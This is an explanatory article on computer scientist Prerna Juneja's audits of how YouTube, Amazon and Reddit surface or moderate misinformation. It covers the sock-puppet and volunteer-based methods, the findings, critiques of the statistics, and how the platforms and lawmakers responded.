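# Prerna Juneja: auditing platforms for misinformation and testing AI models

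## Juneja's career and the first YouTube audit

Prerna Juneja is a computer scientist at Seattle University who measures how often search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots give people false or harmful content. Juneja earned a master's degree in computer science at IIIT Delhi and spent three years at the data-storage company Dell EMC before starting a doctorate at Virginia Tech, according to *DAC Student Spotlight*, a profile from the Discovery Analytics Center, which Juneja joined there. Tanushree Mitra was Juneja's doctoral adviser and became Juneja's most frequent co-author. Both moved to the University of Washington, where Juneja finished the doctorate at the Information School in 2023. Juneja won the university's Graduate School Medal, which goes to one graduate student a year for scholarship with social impact, according to the Graduate School's announcement, *Prerna Juneja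 receives this year's Graduate School Medal Award* (2023). Juneja is now an assistant professor and has worked as an outside tester of OpenAI's models since January 2024, according to Juneja's home page.

Juneja's dissertation proposal, *Towards Understanding, Measuring and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*, divided misinformation into four problems. It is an algorithm problem because ranking and recommendation systems decide which false content people see, and a content moderation problem because a platform can write a rule and fail to apply it. It is also a fact-checking problem (what stops professional checkers from doing their job well) and a design problem (what tools would help them). The finished dissertation, *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation* (Juneja, 2023), keeps all four but groups moderation with algorithms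 because Juneja studied both by auditing.

### What an algorithm audit is

An algorithm audit feeds chosen inputs to a system from outside and checks its outputs for problems. Outside researchers use this method mostly because companies treat their ranking code as a trade secret. Juneja notes that even a researcher who could read the code might learn little from it, because some biases appear only when an algorithm acts on users' data. Platforms publish reports on their own efforts against misinformation, but Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues point out in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021) that these reports are hard to verify when companies are reluctant to share data.

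Auditors differ mainly in where their inputs come from. Some scrape public pages, which is cheap but cannot reveal personalization, meaning changes in what a system shows someone because of that person's traits or past behaviour. Others recruit real volunteers, which is called a crowdsourced audit. The first YouTube audit used sock puppet accounts, which a program runs in imitation of a user so that researchers control everything the "user" does. No other outside method gives as much control, but fake accounts put false signals into a live system, and researchers have to make sure that this does not harm real users.

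### How the 2020 audit worked

By 2019, journalists had for some time been accusing YouTube of leading viewers down a "rabbit hole" of conspiracy videos. Mitra told Business Insider, in remarks that The Hill (2020) reprinted, that "all these reports are talking without any empirical evidence". Researchers had audited search engines for partisan and gender bias, but not for misinformation. In *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020) tested whether a user's age, gender, location or viewing history changes how much misinformation YouTube presents. Most later audits follow the same steps.

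An auditor needs topics on which the truth is settled, so the team started with Wikipedia's lists of conspiracy theories and dropped topics such as the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, where the official investigations were inconclusive. The team then used Google Trends, which reports how often people search for a subject, to pick the five remaining topics with the most YouTube searches between 2016 and 2018. These were theories about the 9/11 attacks, chemtrails (the belief that aircraft trails contain chemicals sprayed on purpose), the flat earth, faked moon landings, and vaccines as a cause of diseases such as autism.

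To choose search terms, the team combined YouTube's autocomplete suggestions with related queries from Google Trends, merged near-duplicates and kept phrases of at most four words, which left 49 queries. Some lean towards a conspiracy theory ("moon hoax") and others are neutral ("moon", "9/11 tribute"). The researchers analysed both kinds together because they wanted the queries real people type, whatever their slant.

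The audit used more than 150 accounts. In the Search experiments, eight new Google accounts covered every combination of two genders and four age bands. To test location, two more bots per topic searched from US states, one where interest in the topic was high and one where it was low (Montana and New Jersey for the flat earth). The Watch experiments used 150 accounts, 30 for each topic. Ten of the 30 watched 20 popular videos promoting the conspiracy theory, ten watched 20 neutral videos, and ten watched 20 videos debunking it. After each video, the bot recorded the up-next recommendation, the video YouTube plays automatically, and the top five recommendations beside the player (the "Top 5"). After watching all 20 videos, the bot ran the searches and saved the first 20 results.

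Two identical users can get different results for reasons unrelated to personalization, and an auditor has to rule these out first. All the bots used the same version of the Firefox browser in private mode, on machines with the same configuration, and searched at the same time. They also waited 20 minutes between queries, because earlier work on Google had found that one search can affect the results of the next if it follows within 11 minutes.

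The bots collected 56,475 videos, 2,943 of them unique. Six annotators developed a detailed coding scheme on a small sample, and the researchers collapsed its codes into three stance labels: +1 for a video that promotes misinformation, 0 for a neutral one and -1 for one that debunks it. Two of the researchers independently coded 158 videos, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and then split the rest between them.

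Of the unique videos, 462 promoted misinformation, 501 debunked it and 1,980 counted as neutral. Most of the neutral videos (1,667) had no conspiracy content, such as a clip of a television talent show. An average score near zero can therefore mean either an even balance of misinformation and debunking or a page of unrelated entertainment.

Finally, the team averaged the stance labels of the videos each group of accounts received and tested whether the averages differed by more than chance would explain. For search results, they also computed a score that gives higher-ranked videos more weight.

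### Age, gender and location

For new accounts, age, gender and location had no significant effect on the amount of misinformation in search results. The p-values were above 0.99 for age and about 0.5 for gender and location, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect. The search topic mattered far more, with chemtrail queries returning significantly more misinformation than queries on any other topic.

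Once accounts had a viewing history, some demographic differences appeared. The team had expected older people and women to receive more misinformation, but found something closer to the reverse. In seven of the eight significant gender differences, male accounts received more misinformation, and in four of those seven they had watched only neutral videos. Juneja suggests that YouTube adjust its recommendations for such vulnerable groups.

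The audit offers only weak evidence that gender affects recommendations, because it used one account for each combination of age and gender within each topic and stance. Male flat-earth viewers aged 50 or older appeared to receive more misinformation than women of the same age, but this compares only two bots, with 100 recommendations each. Tomlein and colleagues later found that bots with the same configuration shared only about 70% of their recommended videos, so two bots can differ considerably even when their gender is the same. The one significant effect of location, on moon-landing recommendations in Ohio and Georgia, has the same weakness.

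### Viewing history and the filter bubble

The study became known for its finding about the filter bubble, which in this research means that engaging with misinformation brings more of it. In the published abstract, Hussein and colleagues report such a bubble in both kinds of recommendation "for all topics, except vaccine controversies". The topic-by-topic results do not quite support that. *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*, a shorter workshop paper by Juneja and Mitra (2020), gives these results, and they agree with those in the dissertation's full account of the study.

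| Topic | Top 5: which accounts received more misinformation | Up-next: which accounts received more misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | Those that watched promoting videos | Those that watched promoting videos |
| Chemtrails | Promoting most, debunking least | Promoting more than debunking |
| Flat earth | Neutral and debunking, both more than promoting | Promoting most, neutral least |
| Moon landing | Promoting and debunking, both more than neutral | Debunking more than neutral |
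| Vaccines | Neutral and debunking, both more than promoting | Debunking most, promoting least |

Only the results for 9/11 and chemtrails fit the description in both columns. The flat-earth results fit it for up-next recommendations but not for the Top 5, where accounts that had watched flat-earth propaganda received less misinformation than the rest. For the moon landing, accounts with a promoting history did not stand out in the up-next column, and the difference that does appear there is barely significant (p = 0.049).

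The overstatement likely comes from the statistical test. The team used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which detects whether any of several groups differ, but not in which direction. The result was significant for every topic in both kinds of recommendation, and Juneja counts the filter-bubble hypothesis as supported on that basis. But a significant difference in the wrong direction is evidence against a bubble. A fairer summary would have been that the audit found a bubble for two topics, mixed results for two, and the opposite for vaccines.

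It is also unclear whether viewing history caused any of these differences, because the bots collected recommendations from the page of whatever video they were watching. Even if YouTube ignored history and only matched each video with similar ones, conspiracy videos would appear more often beside a conspiracy video than beside a debunking one. Search results are a cleaner test because every account typed the same queries after its history was complete. In those results, history made no significant difference for four of the five topics.

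Vaccines were the exception. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos were recommended more debunking videos than other accounts were, and very little misinformation. Among all accounts watching vaccine videos, only 1.2% of Top 5 recommendations and 0.5% of up-next recommendations promoted vaccine hesitancy. In search results, however, accounts with an anti-vaccine history received more misinformation than the others. Juneja and her co-authors' explanation is that YouTube, having promised in early 2019 to recommend fewer anti-vaccine videos, had fixed its recommendations but neglected search.

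That is plausible for the recommendations, though the team had no measurements from before the promise to compare with. The evidence for the claim about search results is much weaker. Its p-value is 0.043, and it comes from one of fifteen tests (five topics, each with search results and two kinds of recommendation). At the 0.05 threshold, fifteen tests with no real effects would produce at least one false positive slightly more than half the time. The effect was no longer significant when the team used the score that takes ranking into account.

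Juneja concluded that YouTube was fixing topics selectively, after bad press, and recommended a more general approach. She said the company should find the most harmful popular topics and check those first. It should also show debunking videos to people who watch conspiracy videos, tell users why it recommends what it does, and audit its own algorithms. A YouTube spokesperson quoted by The Hill replied that the company promotes authoritative content and quickly removes flagged videos that break its policies, but did not address the audit's numbers.

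The authors acknowledged several limits. They ran each query only once, so they could not measure how stable the results were over several days. They ran the Search and Watch experiments three months apart, so they did not compare the two sets of search results. They also tested only locations in the United States. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2025) later showed that location can matter, finding significantly more misinformation in COVID-19 searches run from South Africa than in those run from the United States.

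### The 2021 repeat

In March 2021 Tomlein and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia repeated part of the audit to find out whether YouTube had improved since mid-2019 and whether users can escape a filter bubble by watching debunking videos. They kept the five topics, a subset of the queries, the scoring, the 20-minute waits and all the seed videos still available. They also changed much of the procedure. Each bot watched 40 promoting videos and then 40 debunking ones, searched after every second video, and stopped any video after 30 minutes. Ten bots ran for each topic, all with the same age and location and no stated gender, and the researchers wiped each account's history before reusing it.

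Given YouTube's pledges, they expected the scores to have improved, but overall they had not. On the scale from -1 (all videos debunk misinformation) to +1 (all promote it), the average went from -0.46 to -0.42 for search results and from -0.07 to -0.04 for recommendations. Neither change was statistically significant.

Results for individual topics changed more. Moon-landing recommendations improved, with debunking videos rising from 23% to 40%. Vaccine recommendations, a success in 2019, got worse, as debunking videos fell from 29% to 9% and promoting videos rose from 1% to 8%. Vaccine search results also got worse, though mostly because neutral videos replaced debunking ones. Chemtrail search results seemed to improve and 9/11 recommendations seemed to get worse, but neither change was significant.

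*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an election audit that Juneja later worked on, cites the two studies together as evidence that a platform can write a policy without carrying it out. The overall averages fit that reading, but the paper leaves out the moon landing, where results improved.

The repeat was also a better test of the filter bubble than the original. Each bot watched the promoting videos in random order, so Tomlein and colleagues could compare recommendations at the start and end of a run, and it mattered less which video was playing. The share of promoting videos rose from 14% to 43% for 9/11 and from 2% to 13% for vaccines. The other three topics showed no significant change.

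Search results did not get significantly worse for any topic, including vaccines, over the 40 promoting videos, so the vaccine search bubble of 2019 did not reappear. The 2019 result would not have met the Slovak team's significance threshold of 0.01, which they got by dividing 0.05 by the number of topics.

Debunking videos did help. After bots watched 40 of them in a row, the share of 9/11 recommendations that promoted misinformation was back to 13%, and debunking videos made up 48% of flat-earth recommendations, up from 16%. So bots, at least, could undo the bubble where there was one by watching enough debunking videos.

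It is harder to tell how much of the change since 2019 was due to YouTube. The pandemic had brought many new vaccine videos to the site. Lana Del Rey had released a song with "Chemtrails" in its title, which appeared in the chemtrail results, and one busy conspiracy channel had affected the flat-earth results. Labelling adds some uncertainty too. When the Slovak team re-coded the original seed videos, their agreement with the 2019 labels was 0.69, compared with 0.82 among themselves.

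Other researchers, however, found no strong evidence that YouTube had promoted anti-vaccine sentiment during the pandemic. In their audit, which the University of Illinois News Bureau described in *Study: YouTube did not actively direct users toward anti-vaccine content during COVID-19*, volunteers and paid workers deliberately looked for anti-vaccine videos.

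## The Amazon audit of vaccine misinformation

After auditing YouTube, Juneja and Mitra audited Amazon. Journalists had criticised Amazon for selling anti-vaccine books and quack cures, but the closest earlier study had covered only books that appeared in searches for "vaccine". In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) argued that a shop's search engine is vulnerable because it learns from what people buy, whether or not the product is truthful. This fits a letter from Amazon (2019) to Adam Schiff, then a congressman from California, which listed past purchases, price and a product's title among the factors that decide which products Amazon features.

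The paper reports two audits from 2020. In May the researchers measured what Amazon showed to anyone who searched, and in August they measured how much a shopper's behaviour changed that.

### Searching without an account

Juneja and Mitra started with "vaccine" and "vaccine controversies" and followed Google Trends' lists of related topics until they had ten, including the HPV vaccine and the anti-vaccine campaigner Andrew Wakefield. They took 48 queries on these topics from Google Trends and Amazon's autocomplete. From 2 to 16 May, bots ran every query once a day without logging in and sorted the results by each of Amazon's five filters: "featured" (the default), price (ascending and descending), average customer review and newest arrivals. They collected the top ten results each time, for a total of 36,000 results covering 3,180 different products. The bots also opened the top three products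 and saved the first item in five kinds of recommendation list, such as "Frequently bought together", which added 16,815 items.

The stance labels were the same as in the YouTube audit, but "promoting" extended beyond vaccines to books on homeopathy and other alternatives to Western medicine, and to supplements marketed without official approval as cures for a disease. Products that were unrelated to health, unavailable, unclear or not in English were labelled 0. Juneja labelled 3,367 of the 4,997 products in the two audits. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site labelled the rest, with three workers for each product, and Juneja decided the 34 cases where all three disagreed. Six researchers helped develop the labelling scheme, but the paper reports no measure of agreement for the products that Juneja labelled alone.

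### Input, output and ranking bias

A search engine can favour misinformation by returning products that promote it or by ranking those products near the top. To measure the two effects separately, Juneja and Mitra used three scores from a study of partisan bias in Twitter search.

Input bias is the mean stance label of the list, ignoring order. For output bias, the researchers first calculate a running mean at each position: B(1) is the label of the first product, B(2) the mean of the first two, and so on to B(n). Output bias is the average of B(1) to B(n), so products near the top count more. In a list of ten, the first product has about 29 times the weight of the last. Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias. The same three products in opposite orders show how this works:

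| Stance labels, top to bottom | Running means | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, -1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| -1, 0, +1 | -1, -0.5, 0 | 0 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

Ranking bias means little by itself. A page where all ten products promote misinformation has a ranking bias of zero, because their order makes no difference.

The three scores, averaged over all queries, were above zero for every filter except newest arrivals. The topic "vaccination" had the highest output bias, at 0.63 in the default order, followed by Wakefield at 0.53. The query "vaccine" reached 0.99 under at least one filter, the score a page would get if its first nine products promoted misinformation and the tenth were neutral.

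That result matters more than most of the other high scores, because many of the worst-scoring queries were searches for misinformation, such as "anti vaccine books". Juneja and Mitra pooled slanted and neutral queries, so the averages partly reflect which queries the bots typed. They acknowledge that bad results are much worse for a neutral query than for a slanted one.

The paper also attributes some patterns to Amazon's ranking algorithm that probably have a simpler cause. Eight of the ten topics had a positive ranking bias when the bots sorted from lowest to highest price, but price determines that order, so the misinformation was probably cheaper. Customer ratings have a similar effect. Sorting by average review gave the highest output bias of all, and the seven popular anti-vaccine and alternative-medicine books that the team picked for the August audit had 4.7 to 4.9 stars, compared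 with 4.2 to 4.7 for the seven debunking books. Only the "featured" order is Amazon's own, and six of the ten topics had a positive ranking bias under it.

### What the percentages count

The paper reports that 10.47% of search results promoted misinformation and 8.99% debunked it. Among recommendations, 12.95% promoted it and about 2% debunked it.

These figures are easy to misread because they don't measure the share of misinformation in what a shopper sees. The recommendation figure is 240 promoting products out of 1,853 different ones, counting each product once however often it appeared. The search figure appears to work the same way, which would make it 333 products out of 3,180. Schiff (2021), in a later letter to Amazon, took the search figure to mean that over 10% of the results of vaccine searches contained misinformation. GeekWire's *COVID-19 conspiracy books still featured on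 Amazon months after inquiries from lawmakers* went further, describing the study as flagging about 5,000 products linked to misinformation, which is roughly the number the team labelled in total, whatever the products' stance.

Counting each recommended product once understates how often Amazon recommended misinformation. The mean stance was 0.109 across the 1,853 different products but 0.417 across all 16,815 recommendations. The mean of these labels cannot be higher than the share of items labelled +1, so at least 41.7% of the recommendations the bots saw promoted misinformation, more than three times the published percentage. This share does not represent what a typical shopper would see, because the bots opened only the top results for a set of vaccine queries, some of them slanted.

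In all five kinds of recommendation list, pages for products that promoted misinformation recommended more of it than other pages did. In four of the five, pages for debunking products also recommended more of it than neutral pages did, so a parent who opened a book defending vaccines could find books attacking them listed below it. The sponsored lists, which sellers pay to appear in, contained 98 different products that promoted misinformation.

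The August audit was a better test for a filter bubble than the May audit. Juneja and Mitra use that term for the pattern in May, but the bots then had no history, and a shop that simply places similar books together would produce the same result.

### Accounts with a history

From 12 to 18 August, 40 bots ran 40 Amazon accounts. Thirty-six of the accounts built a history through one of six actions: searching for a product, clicking on it, adding it to the cart, marking a positive review as helpful, following an author or other contributor, or searching for the product on Google. Each of these accounts used one product a day for a week, and its products all promoted vaccine misinformation, all debunked it or were all neutral. Each combination of action and product type had two accounts, because one bot could not finish all the searches in 24 hours.

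The researchers avoided actions that could affect real sellers and customers. The bots added books to the cart but never bought them, and they wrote no reviews. Marking a review as helpful did not raise its public count of helpful votes, because the accounts had never bought anything.

The other four accounts measured noise. Two control accounts ran the same searches without building a history, and each had a twin that did the same things at the same time. Any difference between a control and its twin must be noise. An account's history had an effect only if the account's results differed from the control's by more than the twin's did.

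Juneja and Mitra compared lists of results using the Jaccard index, which is the share of products two lists have in common, and Kendall's tau, which measures how closely their order agrees (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In the default "featured" order, the controls and their twins had a Jaccard index below 0.8 and a tau below 0.2. Juneja and Mitra suspect that Amazon adds some randomness to these results. Because of the noise, they could not tell whether history changes the featured results, which are presumably the ones most shoppers see. Comparing the average stance of the results, instead of the overlap between lists, might have avoided some of the noise. The other three filters tested showed little noise and no personalization. Autocomplete showed no personalization either.

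Homepages changed only for accounts that had clicked on products. Accounts that clicked on misinformation then saw the most misinformation on their homepages, followed by those that clicked on neutral products and then those that clicked on debunking products. By the fourth day, accounts that had clicked on misinformative books or marked reviews of them as helpful had homepages on which every product the researchers analysed promoted misinformation.

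The homepage results are the paper's strongest evidence of a filter bubble. Unlike the recommendations beside a YouTube video, a homepage is not tied to any one item, and these accounts differed in their past activity. However, the sample was small, because the researchers analysed two products from each recommendation list and a homepage had at most three lists.

Accounts that added the same books to their carts got less misinformation on their homepages than accounts that only clicked. Juneja and Mitra concluded that Amazon pushes misinformation hardest at people who have shown interest but no intention to buy. They did not test another possible explanation. Adding a product to the cart brings up an extra list, "Inspired by your shopping trends", and if that list contained less misinformation, it would lower the average for the whole page.

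Juneja and Mitra acknowledge that a week is short and that few real people would click only on anti-vaccine books for seven days. A mixed click history might produce a much weaker filter bubble.

### What the authors asked of Amazon

Some of the paper's proposals would only inform shoppers. Amazon could show a meter of how much misinformation is in a page of results, link to an encyclopedia, or warn people when they open a book by a known anti-vaccine author. Others would change what Amazon promotes. Juneja and Mitra wanted it to stop accepting sponsorship for misinformative health books, set minimum quality standards for products, hire people to rate its search results as Google does, and make misinformation count against a product in ranking and recommendations. They also mention the "extreme" option of banning anti-vaccine products or disabling searches for them, as Pinterest had done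 with some queries.

They doubted that Amazon would do any of this without sustained pressure, and argued that audits help create that pressure by making the biases of commercial algorithms public. They noted that earlier audits had led companies to improve their systems.

In Amazon's first response, a spokesperson said the company offers "a variety of viewpoints" and that its tools are not designed to favour any of them, according to Government Technology's *Academic Study Some Algorithms Promote Vaccine Misinfo*. But Amazon had recently put a banner linking to federal vaccine information above results for "vaccine".

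On 9 March 2021, about two months after the study came out, Amazon went further and gave some anti-vaccine books an internal "Do Not Promote" label. An email quoted by National Review defined them as books "whose primary purpose is to persuade readers vaccines are unsafe or ineffective". The emails became public through a Republican-led investigation. *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a House Judiciary Committee staff report, quotes an Amazon employee who attributed the request for the label to criticism from the Biden administration, which had complained to the company a week earlier. Amazon was also expecting a critical article from BuzzFeed. The company evidently responded to pressure, but these emails suggest that it came from the White House rather than the audit.

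Members of Congress used the audit that September. Schiff cited it when he asked Amazon how the company stops its recommendations from spreading false health information. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose staff had run their own searches, asked for a public report within 14 days and a plan to change the algorithms. According to GeekWire, Amazon told Warren that its search and recommendations are meant to help customers find products they want to buy, and did not promise the plan she had asked for.

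It is unclear how much effect the "Do Not Promote" label had. When GeekWire's reporters searched for "COVID-19" that December, logged out and with a cleared browser, a book Warren had named was still among the top four results. Mitra told them that the study's keywords still brought up similar anti-vaccine books.

### The objection about book sales

Most of these books are legal to sell, and critics object that restricting them restricts lawful speech. The law professor Jonathan Turley (2024), in *Why Burn Books When You Can Bury Them*, treats even refusing to promote a book as a form of censorship. Amazon told Schiff in 2019 that it was "mindful of a global history fraught with book censorship".

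As a constitutional argument, this applies to officials, not to researchers who ask a company to change its own shop. Even officials have some freedom to make such requests. After Warren named the book, its authors and publisher sued her and lost an appeal over a preliminary injunction. In *Kennedy, Jr. v. Warren*, judges Watford and Bennett (2023) agreed on that outcome but disagreed about how close her letter came to a threat. Watford, for the majority, held that it was an attempt to persuade, since a single senator had no power to punish Amazon and there was no evidence that the company had changed its algorithms in response. Bennett thought a reasonable reader could find parts of it coercive.

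The objection is stronger as a point about readers, who lose something if a dominant bookseller hides a book, no matter who asked it to. The loss is clearest with a ban. Warnings and a refusal to sell advertising leave the book available, and changes to ranking fall somewhere in between. Amazon has to list some books first anyway, and ranking them by sales is also a choice.

Deciding which books to demote is the harder problem. The seven books the audit used to represent misinformation included *Herbal Antibiotics*, which recommends natural alternatives for treating drug-resistant bacteria. It may give bad medical advice, but it is not an anti-vaccine book. One researcher's label is good enough for estimating an average, but if a shop hid books on that basis, authors would need a way to challenge its mistakes.

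### Since the audit

No one appears to have repeated the vaccine audit, so its figures describe Amazon in 2020, not in 2026. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) also examines Amazon's search engine, but for how paid placements affect the quality of results, not for health misinformation. For a similar study of TikTok, *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), researchers used 30 accounts to collect 9,020 search results about breast cancer and alternative medicine. They labelled 21.8% of the 7,199 results relevant to cancer as possible misinformation.

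## Whether platforms enforce their rules: YouTube, Reddit and fact-checkers

In December 2020 YouTube said it would remove videos claiming that mass fraud had changed the result of that year's US presidential election. It also said that misleading election videos would not feature prominently in search results or recommendations. About two years after the vote, Juneja, Mitra and Md Momen Bhuiyan of Virginia Tech checked whether YouTube was enforcing these policies. In *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* they call this a post hoc audit, meaning an audit of a past event that still matters.

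Waiting gives the company time to act, so it can't blame a slow start for any misinformation that remains, but the audit can't show what voters saw during the election. The team drew on a set of about 12,000 YouTube videos that people had shared on Twitter in arguments about voter fraud, and only about 8,900 were still available by the time of the audit.

### Real accounts instead of bots

The earlier YouTube and Amazon audits used sock puppet accounts, which are usually criticized for not behaving like real users. Few real people have watched 20 conspiracy videos and nothing else, so results from a bot with that history may only describe how the algorithm treats an extreme case.

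The team recruited 99 volunteers in the United States for this crowdsourced audit, and 94 stayed for all nine days. Each installed TubeCapture, a browser extension that used the volunteer's own YouTube account in background windows. Every day it opened five "seed" videos about the election, watched each for two minutes and then followed the up-next recommendation five times in a row, a sequence called a trail. It also ran 88 searches. Some queries came from Google Trends and others from creators' tags on videos shared by promoters of the fraud claims.

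The extension did all this in two windows at once, a normal one where the volunteer was logged in and an incognito one where YouTube does not personalize. The difference between them measures personalization. There were 45 seed videos, 15 for each stance. Every volunteer got the supporting seeds on days 1 to 3, the neutral seeds on days 4 to 6 and the opposing seeds on days 7 to 9. Between stages the extension deleted the history it had created, partly to protect the volunteers' future recommendations.

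Because the order never varied, the effect of a seed's stance can't be separated from the effect of anything else that changed over the nine days. The design also depends on deletion working. YouTube says it does, and Juneja found it took effect almost immediately, but she tested it with only a few videos and queries.

The extension collected about 47,000 different videos, too many to label by hand. Researchers and paid workers labelled 1,741, and the team trained a classifier on these to label the rest. The classifier was 91% accurate, but even a low error rate matters when the target is rare. Only 431 videos, less than 1% of the total, were labelled "supporting". If the classifier wrongly gave that label to just one in a hundred irrelevant videos, nearly all 431 would be mistakes.

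The classifier also used each channel's political leaning as an input, so the paper's finding that Fox News supplied the most supporting videos is partly circular. The authors disclose that everyone who helped develop the labelling rules leaned left or centre-left.

### Search results

YouTube barely personalized its search results. The normal and incognito windows returned nearly the same videos, and Democrats, Republicans and independents got equal amounts of misinformation. For 84 of the 88 queries, the top ten results leaned towards videos opposing the fraud claims. Searches about fraud brought up more debunking than general searches such as "presidential election 2020", which suggests that YouTube had paid particular attention to the fraud searches.

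The four exceptions were "voting machine fraud", "ballots in garbage", "ballots thrown out" and "stop the seal", which had the worst score of all. The correctly spelled "stop the steal" was also on the query list but was not an exception. If "stop the seal" is not a typo in the paper, the difference may reflect what researchers call a data void, a query with little reliable material behind it. Platforms can easily miss a common misspelling.

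The paper also credits YouTube with showing a diversity of sources. It measures diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every channel on a page has the same number of videos. The coefficient was below 0.3 for about 96% of queries. But a page with ten videos from ten left-leaning channels would also score zero. CNN appeared in the results for 62% of queries, and eight of the ten most frequent channels leaned left. Viewers who distrust those channels may not find the debunking persuasive.

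### Recommendations

Up-next trails were highly personalized to the volunteers' histories, but the normal and incognito trails contained about the same amount of misinformation on average (p = 0.53).

The paper nevertheless reports a filter bubble. In all three political groups, trails from supporting seeds had the highest misinformation bias scores, averaging above zero, and trails from opposing seeds had the lowest. The authors describe the amount of misinformation as small and say the effect was stronger for opposing videos.

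Another set of results in the same paper casts doubt on half of that finding. The authors counted how often a video of one stance led to a video of another. Adding up all the steps that end in a supporting video, and all those that end in an opposing one, gives the make-up of the recommendations themselves:

| Seed videos | Recommendations supporting the fraud claims (Democrats / Republicans / independents) | Recommendations opposing them (same order) |
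|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1.8% / 2.6% / 4.2% | 8.5% / 5.5% / 6.2% |
| Neutral | 3.3% / 4.6% / 5.1% | 5.8% / 3.6% / 5.7% |
| Opposing | 0.9% / 1.0% / 1.0% | 25.1% / 22.8% / 25.9% |

These figures don't fit a filter bubble. People who started from a supporting video got more debunking than misinformation, and they got less misinformation than people who started from a neutral video.

The two sets of results probably conflict because the published score includes the seed as part of the trail. A supporting seed would then raise the score regardless of what YouTube recommended next. A neutral seed would add nothing, and the two sets do agree for neutral seeds, where both are negative for Democrats and independents. In any case, the differences between supporting and neutral seeds are small enough that labelling errors could have produced them.

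The result for opposing seeds is much more solid, since about a quarter of the recommendations that followed also opposed the fraud claims. But this may have little to do with stance, because several opposing seeds came from comedy programmes, and YouTube tends to follow one clip from a programme with another. In trails where *Last Week Tonight* appeared, its channel supplied more than three of the five recommendations on average. Juneja and her co-authors suggest that YouTube could use the pattern to lead people from misinformation to debunking, but that would only work if YouTube recommended a comedy clip to someone who had just watched a video supporting the fraud claims.

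### What viewers choose

Using real people's accounts and histories answers only part of the objection to sock puppets, because the viewing was still scripted. TubeCapture always accepted the up-next video, whereas a person might pick something else, search for a favourite channel or close the tab. The volunteers might never have opened the seed videos themselves. Only 22% of them agreed, strongly or somewhat, that the election had been stolen, so the audit provides little evidence about committed believers.

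This matters for deciding who is responsible. Changing YouTube's algorithm should help a great deal if people reach misleading videos mainly through its recommendations, but less if they seek the videos out. The election audit cites work on both sides. James Bisbee and colleagues had volunteers click through recommendations in autumn 2020 to test whether people who doubted the election's legitimacy were getting more videos about fraud. Annie Chen and colleagues found that people with high levels of racial resentment saw more extremist content on YouTube, typically because they subscribed to extremist channels.

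Viewers choose their subscriptions, though an algorithm may have introduced them to the channels. The TubeCapture data cannot separate the viewer's choice from the algorithm's influence, but they suggest that subscriptions only partly explain up-next recommendations, since for half the volunteers, at most 10% of up-next videos came from channels they subscribed to. The authors recommend that future audits track what people actually watch across several platforms and survey their opinions at the same time.

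### What became of the rule

YouTube dropped the rule in June 2023, less than two months after the paper was presented. The company announced that it would stop removing videos that falsely claimed fraud in the 2020 and earlier US presidential elections, arguing that removals could curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that YouTube would give creators a chance to return if it had banned them for repeatedly breaking election and COVID-19 rules that no longer applied.

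The audit's figures therefore describe YouTube under a rule that no longer exists. They would be a useful baseline for studying whether dropping the rule changed what people see. The rule covered removals, but the audit mostly measured ranking, which YouTube can adjust whether or not it deletes anything.

### The same searches from two countries

A company can also enforce the same rule better in one country than in another. Jung and colleagues tested whether this was true of YouTube's COVID-19 policy from 30 January to 9 February 2023. They returned to using sock puppets, partly because searching for misinformation on volunteers' accounts could affect what YouTube later showed the volunteers. Twelve bots, two in each of three US and three South African cities, ran 48 English queries under four sorting filters. The fact-checking organisation PesaCheck chose the queries' eight topics, which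 included 5G masts and Bill Gates.

Of the 915,440 results, the team mainly analysed the top ten for each search. In those, 31.55% of videos supported misinformation and 36.03% opposed it. The 31.55% figure partly reflects queries such as "plandemic" and "bill gates vaccine chip", and it averages over filters that most people never use.

Under YouTube's default filter, the average misinformation bias score was -0.26 in the United States and -0.21 in South Africa, both leaning towards debunking. The reported effect is large (r = 0.86), but that statistic measures how consistently one group scores above the other, not by how much. Every South African daily score was higher than every American one, but the gap between the averages is only 0.05 on a scale from -1 to +1. Changing the eighth video on a page of ten results from neutral to misinformation would shift the page's score by about that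 much.

The gap reversed when the team counted the top 40 or 50 results, and also when they sorted by rating. Jung and colleagues read the first reversal as a sign that YouTube pushes misinformation down the page in the United States rather than removing it. They consider the top ten results more important because few people scroll further.

The statistical tests treat each city's score on each day as a separate observation, but the bots repeated the same queries for ten days and must often have received the same videos, so the difference looks more certain than it is. The English-only queries are a bigger limitation. Only about 10% of South Africans speak English at home, and critics had complained specifically that YouTube's moderation neglected other languages, so the audit may have missed the languages in which enforcement is weakest.

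### Reddit's volunteer moderators

Volunteers do much of the enforcement on Reddit. They run the site's communities, called subreddits, and add their own rules to the company's. In 2018 Reddit announced that it was bringing its moderation into line with the Santa Clara Principles, under which platforms should publish how much they remove, tell users what they removed and why, and offer an appeal. Juneja's 2020 study, *Through the Looking Glass*, examined whether the volunteers also follow these principles.

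The researchers collected public moderation logs from 204 subreddits over five months. The logs covered more than half a million removals by people and AutoModerator, a bot each subreddit can program with its own filters. The researchers also interviewed 13 moderators.

Practice fell well short of the standard. Subreddits often used AutoModerator to block newcomers whose karma (a score based on other users' votes) was too low, and to remove comments containing words on a list. None of the subreddits stated these practices in its rules, and they did not notify the people affected, so a newcomer could post without ever learning that nobody else had seen it. There was no standard way to appeal.

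Reddit as a whole may be worse, because the study could only include subreddits with public logs, and moderators who publish their logs probably care more than most about openness.

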